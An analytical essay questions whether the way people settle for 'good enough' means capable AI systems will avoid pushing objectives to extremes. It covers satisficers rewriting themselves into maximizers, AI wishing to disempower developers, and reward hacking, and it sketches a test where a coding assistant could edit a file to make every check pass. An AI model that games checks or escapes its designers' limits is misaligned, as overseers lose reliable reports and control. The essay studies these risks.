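Designers have to build restraint into a quantilizer. The comparison with people suggests that capable AI systems might show restraint even if nobody builds it in. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Capable people examine few options and often stop at one that is good enough.
2. So capable people do not maximize.
3. So a chooser can be capable without maximizing.
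4. So a capable AI system need not push its objective to extremes.

Writers on AI risk have defended parts of this argument, but the full four-line version is a reconstruction. Each line seems to follow from the one before only because "maximize" has several meanings, so the table uses one meaning at a time.

| If maximizing means | Do capable people avoid it? | Would avoiding it keep results moderate? |
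|---|---|---|
| Examining every option | Almost always | No, because a short search can end at the top of the scale |
| Wanting the best | Often | Not by itself, because a "good enough" standard can be very high |
| Reliably getting results near the top | Often, but the best chess players come fairly close | Yes, by definition |

The evidence about how people search and when they stop belongs to the top two rows, but the conclusion about AI depends on the bottom row. To support that conclusion, someone would have to show that capable people get much worse results than they could have, and that whatever limits them would also limit a capable AI system.

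The words "need not" are also ambiguous. If they mean only that a capable system with moderate results is possible, a single example would prove the claim. But the argument is reassuring only if capable systems will probably be moderate, and that depends on how developers build and train them.

### Pseudo-agents and thermostats

The closest published argument is in Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the usual reasoning that superhuman AI would probably ruin humanity's future (an existential risk, or "x-risk"). One well-defined version of that reasoning assumes that such systems will be utility maximizers, which always take the action that scores highest on a single fixed function, given their beliefs. Grace points out that this requires more computation than any physical system can perform, so anything that pursues goals in practice only approximates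 a utility maximizer. She calls these approximations pseudo-agents and counts people among them ("We are all pseudo-agents, at best").

But we can't infer a useful limit on an agent's results from the impossibility of perfect maximization. No program can work through all of chess either, so Stockfish is a pseudo-agent too, and it still plays better than any human.

Grace does not take comfort from the human case either. She describes a rough spectrum of goal-directed systems that starts with a simple thermostat, followed further along by one that also controls the windows. A system near the far end keeps a room at 68 degrees by seizing every well-priced opportunity to do so, such as upgrading the house, buying research or building a mining empire. She thinks people may not be very far along this spectrum but already resemble maximizers closely enough to be alarming.

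She places her hope in systems that are less like maximizers than people are. These *weak pseudo-agents* make some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about or changing themselves to pursue it more consistently. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, each linking a situation to a movement. It could reliably tidy a house, but she wouldn't expect it to discover a strange new way to do so.

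In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner also said that humans and their goals are "not necessarily very well modeled as just objective maximization". He granted that in a trivial sense they have to be. Whatever humanity does, it maximizes a function that gives 1 to the actual history of the universe and 0 to every other history.

Turner was talking about how to describe what people want. In the same interview, he said that if something chose among whole futures by scoring them, very few scoring functions would avoid catastrophe. He therefore considers maximization a poor way to specify goals, but that doesn't mean he expects capable systems to be mild.

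A defender of the argument might say instead that people do better by not trying to maximize. The blogger nostalgebraist raised a difficulty with such claims in an essay that readers of the online forum LessWrong discussed under the title *Recursive Goodhart's Law*. To show that a cautious rule of thumb beats a calculated optimum, one has to name a standard, such as how much money each person ends up with, and the cautious person then scores higher by that standard. The success of rules of thumb may therefore show that calculating an optimum is a poor way to get good results, but it gives no reason to expect modest results from a system with excellent rules of thumb.

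### Why people leave value unclaimed

A better argument would start from people's results. People don't take all the value available to them. For example, a plumber with enough customers turns down work, and a guest leaves a free buffet after two plates. Whether a capable AI system would do the same depends on why people do it.

One reason is that people have many goals and get less and less from pursuing any one of them. Suppose the plumber divides ten hours between w hours of work and h hours with her family.

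| What she values | Total value | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Both, and each extra hour adds less than the last | √w + √h | 5 hours each |
| Both, and each extra hour adds the same amount | 1.1w + h | All 10 at work |
| Only work, and each extra hour adds less than the last | √w | All 10 at work |

She stops work after five hours only when she has both a second goal and diminishing returns. If she lacks either, she works all ten. She maximizes her total in all three rows, so stopping early doesn't show that she has settled for less than she could get.

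This explanation carries over to AI only if the system also has the other goals, in roughly the same proportions. If developers give a system the plumber's interest in work but not her concern for her family, they have built the kind of system described in the bottom row.

A system might instead have different goals in different situations, so that no single goal takes over. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, doubts that this would be stable. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to do better in future. Similarly, long-term goals would give a system an incentive to combine or remove goals that apply only in some situations, and competent research requires at least some long-term goals. Gillen is unsure how hard the inconsistencies would be to remove.

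Grace adds that a system could try to correct itself and fail. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences run in a circle. If it notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and decides to value the two equally, the circle remains. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful corrections, but says she doesn't know.

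Developers could also try to use diminishing returns. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when it is easy to provide, so that they don't have to do anything immoral or subversive to get it. The essay compares this to a state that meets its citizens' basic needs, and acknowledges that both policies can backfire. Citizens who no longer struggle for food have more time to organize a rebellion. Similarly, if an AI system's wishes are mostly easy to satisfy but it also wants to disempower its developers, satisfying the easy wishes could let it give all its attention to disempowering them.

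Norms hold people back too. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She thinks buyers of AI systems may have the same preference. If highly goal-driven systems tend to surprise and harm their users, the most profitable system will be one that does most of what the user wants without too many side effects. She imagines an AI system that plans and forecasts to make Walmart profitable, but doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed it to. Even so, she expects the market to favour systems that are more goal-driven than would be best for society, since some side effects fall on people other than the user.

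Supporting this version of the argument would require evidence that people pass up gains they know about, could take and would not be punished for taking. *The Natural State is Goodhart* claims almost the opposite, that everyone constantly drifts towards whatever the local incentives reward, and that groups do so even more. Its example is a series of effective altruism conferences, whose organizers' reports dwell on how much people enjoyed themselves and how many connections they made. This example illustrates the drift without measuring it, but most people could supply others.

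A former student gives an example in the discussion of *Recursive Goodhart's Law*. The student passed exams by using old papers to find the kinds of problem the professor tended to set, and studying only those. It felt like cheating, even without hidden notes, and the student confessed to a professor. He replied that most students worked this way. In his view, anyone intelligent enough to cheat on a well-designed exam could have passed it fairly.

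The student followed the norm against hidden notes and tried to raise the exam score by the means that remained. Norms can therefore limit which options people use without making them try less hard with the rest. If the professor was right, the results were acceptable because the exam was good. An AI system that learns from human writing may pick up human norms, but it may lose them if later training rewards it for breaking them.

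People also ignore gains too far in the future. In one of Grace's examples, a person who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering money to invest in better chess-playing. That player will still look for the strongest move. A short horizon limits how far the effects of optimization spread, but optimization within the game can be just as strong. Because people often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, Grace expects limited demand for AI systems with very long-term goals, though she allows that such goals might arise in training anyway.

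Finally, many people leave value unclaimed because they have no way to get it. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the difference comes from discoveries that other people made and passed on. Each person may have searched only a little, but their discoveries add up. Modern people's results are extreme compared with those of their ancestors, even if they are modest compared with what is physically possible. Here too, how much optimization there seems to be depends on the baseline.

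AI systems may get most of this accumulated knowledge from the internet. Their ability to use it depends partly on what people allow them, such as legal rights, wages or positions of authority. Limiting an AI system's power can therefore restrain it for as long as the limits hold, but we learn little from this about what the system would do with more power. Grace notes that even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interest. She expects such incentives to keep a narrower range of goals in check when the creature is more capable.

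The gap between people's results and the best possible results also depends on the task. Nobody can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and Grace suggests that forks may already be about 95% as good as forks can be. A person who makes excellent forks and stops there hasn't shown much restraint. But in a contest, there is more to gain as long as the opponent keeps improving. Studies of human moderation would need to look at tasks where much better results are possible, and at people who were able to achieve them.

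### A satisficer can still go to extremes

Developers might try to avoid these complications by building a system that stops once a result is good enough. Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this would not make the system safe. His satisficer meets its goal once its *expected utility*, the probability-weighted total from Simon's account of economic man, reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, the satisficer can stop when it assigns a 90% probability to having made ten paperclips.

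A satisficer can reach its threshold of expected utility by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so its expected utility is at least as high as the satisficer's. If the task is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, rewriting is the easier way to reach the threshold.

One reader gave an example in which the change is necessary. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, he offers her ten.

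- As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target.
- As a maximizer, she would refuse the nine and take the ten, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

So she has to become a maximizer before the toss to meet her own modest standard. Another reader noted that she could also meet it by choosing a whole strategy in advance instead of judging each move separately. She would then behave like a maximizer without rewriting herself.

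The example depends on what "satisficer" means. If ten paperclips are worth no more to her than nine, both plans have an expected value of 8.5 and she has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an agent already maximizes a quantity with a ceiling. A ceiling also isn't enough to make an agent stop. Once it has made enough paperclips, it might keep counting them, because each count could make it slightly more certain that it has enough.

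The two kinds of satisficer treat gambles with a tiny chance of a huge payoff differently. One reader imagined a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips. It produces ten paperclips on average, so a satisficer that needs only an average of nine could accept it. The gamble is worth almost nothing to a satisficer that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth.

A satisficing rule also doesn't settle which acceptable option the system will take. LessWrong's index page *Satisficer* lists Armstrong's later post "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" (2015). DeepMind's searchless chess network had a mild form of this problem when it rated every forced mate at 100% and sometimes drifted into a draw. In the discussion of Armstrong's first post, one reader suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition.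 Another pointed out that it might build a helper to gather resources, and the helper could continue after the satisficer had reached its target.

Another objection was that an agent that wants enough of several things can't safely maximize one of them, since this might ruin its chances with the others. Armstrong replied that such an agent still has a single goal. Each thing it wants has a surplus, which is the amount the agent has minus the amount it requires, and the agent is satisfied when the smallest surplus is above zero. Like any other satisficer, it could meet this goal by maximizing that number. The reader answered that the combined goal would still be safer, because humans care about hundreds or thousands of things, and it would be hard to secure most of them while completely wrecking one that the designers forgot.

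A system could plausibly protect something left out of its goals if that thing is linked to them. For example, people must be healthy enough to enjoy good food, warm houses and cheap travel, so a system that secured all three might also protect health. But food, houses and travel could all improve while a rare species of frog died out.

Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed safeguards, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. His argument shows that drastic actions can satisfy a modest standard, but not how often a satisficer would choose them over mild ones, so it doesn't establish his conclusion. A designer who wants mild actions has to find a way to favour them, as well as telling the system when to stop.

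*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes research on systems that aim for a set level of something, rather than at least that level. In the simplest version, the system tries to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. If the target is nine paperclips, an expected ten misses it, so turning into a paperclip maximizer would usually miss it too. But the target alone still permits an extreme gamble, because a one in 10^100 chance of making 9 × 10^100 paperclips has an expected value of exactly nine. The design would need further conditions to rule that out.

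### Pressure without search

Anyone who rejects the argument from human satisficing can easily make the opposite mistake of treating every long search as dangerous. A thermostat that compared a million ways of timing the boiler would search far more than one that chose between the boiler and a mining company, yet it would be much less worrying.

A system can also shift results a long way without searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition a bottle cap is not an optimizer, however well it keeps the water in. The definition is useful for asking what a trained system might do in new situations, because a system that searches for ways to achieve its objective may find some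 that never came up in training. But it classifies systems by how they work inside, so it doesn't measure how far they shift results.

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, explained the difference in the discussion of *Recursive Goodhart's Law*. Another participant had suggested that optimization occurs wherever there is a feedback loop. Demski replied that an agent might follow a hardwired policy that steers towards a distant goal, with no internal loop that represents the goal or checks progress towards it. He would still call this optimization in the broad sense because the world ends up surprisingly high on the metric, which is the idea behind Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits.

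Demski recommended dividing optimization into more careful concepts, starting with selection and control. Selection means evaluating many candidates and keeping a good one, as best-of-n sampling does. Control means acting in one situation as it unfolds, as a guided missile does. The missile can't try many routes and keep the best, but by adjusting its course it hits the target far more often than an unguided one.

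This makes Grace's household robot less reassuring. Its fixed rules don't look for strange new ways to tidy the house. But if training selected those rules for a high tidiness score, they may already include a strange method that scored well, such as throwing the children's toys out of the window. The robot would then do this without searching. Rules can also work in new cases, as when the searchless chess networks solve puzzles they never saw in training.

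### Systems that overshoot and systems that stop short

Researchers can test directly how far a trained system pushes its objective. *Reward hacking* usually means optimizing the reward as specified in a way that defeats its purpose. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, calls it a chief concern in AI alignment and illustrates it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter.

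Gao and colleagues' language models overshot in this way, and so did the chess network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles. That network plays without a search tree. The pressure toward a high puzzle score came from its training, so we don't need to suppose that the network wanted one.

Trained systems also sometimes stop short of the best option. In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Leela's policy network dropped a forcing solution for a quieter move, which looked like moderation. But comparing the positions one move ahead would nearly always have corrected the mistake, so a very small amount of extra search could override the network's tendency toward quieter moves.

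A system that does not take a better option may not know about it, may misjudge it, or may recognise that it is better and decline it. Only the last is restraint. A hypothetical test might score a coding assistant by the number of automatic checks its program passes.

1. The testers leave a shortcut in the task, such as a file that the assistant could edit to make every check pass.
2. They tell the assistant that it may use the shortcut, and record how often it does.
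3. They ask it to write a working program, without permission to use the shortcut, and record the same thing.
4. They repeat the test after further training on the score.

If the assistant uses the shortcut 95% of the time with permission and 2% without, it is showing restraint in this setting. If the figures are 3% and 2%, it probably can't find the shortcut or doesn't know how to use it, and its moderate behaviour could disappear as soon as it becomes more capable.

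Even an assistant with real restraint can produce hacked programs often when a company selects the best of many attempts. Suppose the assistant has a 2% chance of using the shortcut on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and its honest programs never pass every check. If the company runs it 20 times on each task and keeps the program with the highest score, it will end up with a hacked program about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98^20). With 100 attempts, this rises to 87%. A test of single attempts would miss this effect because it comes from how the company uses the assistant.

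None of these points proves that capable AI systems will push their objectives to extremes. If one argument for moderation fails, systems may still be moderate for other reasons, including the buyers' preferences that Grace describes. People who expect extremes need their own evidence. Some rely on *coherence arguments*, according to which a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them more consistent and so becomes more like a utility maximizer. Grace broadly accepts that this pressure exists, but replies that how fast it would change a particular system, and how much change it would take to cause a disaster, are empirical questions.

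Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that earlier work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the case for existential risk avoids them. They also argue that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. A modified case could work without perfect maximizers, since a system needs only enough optimization pressure on a bad enough objective to do serious harm.

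Grace said what she would expect to see if the forces towards maximization were too weak to matter. Companies would easily build systems that don't pursue goals, incoherent systems would never make themselves more coherent, and training would never unexpectedly produce an agent. One well-documented counterexample would refute either of the last two predictions, but we would have to measure the resulting system to show how strongly it pursues its goals.
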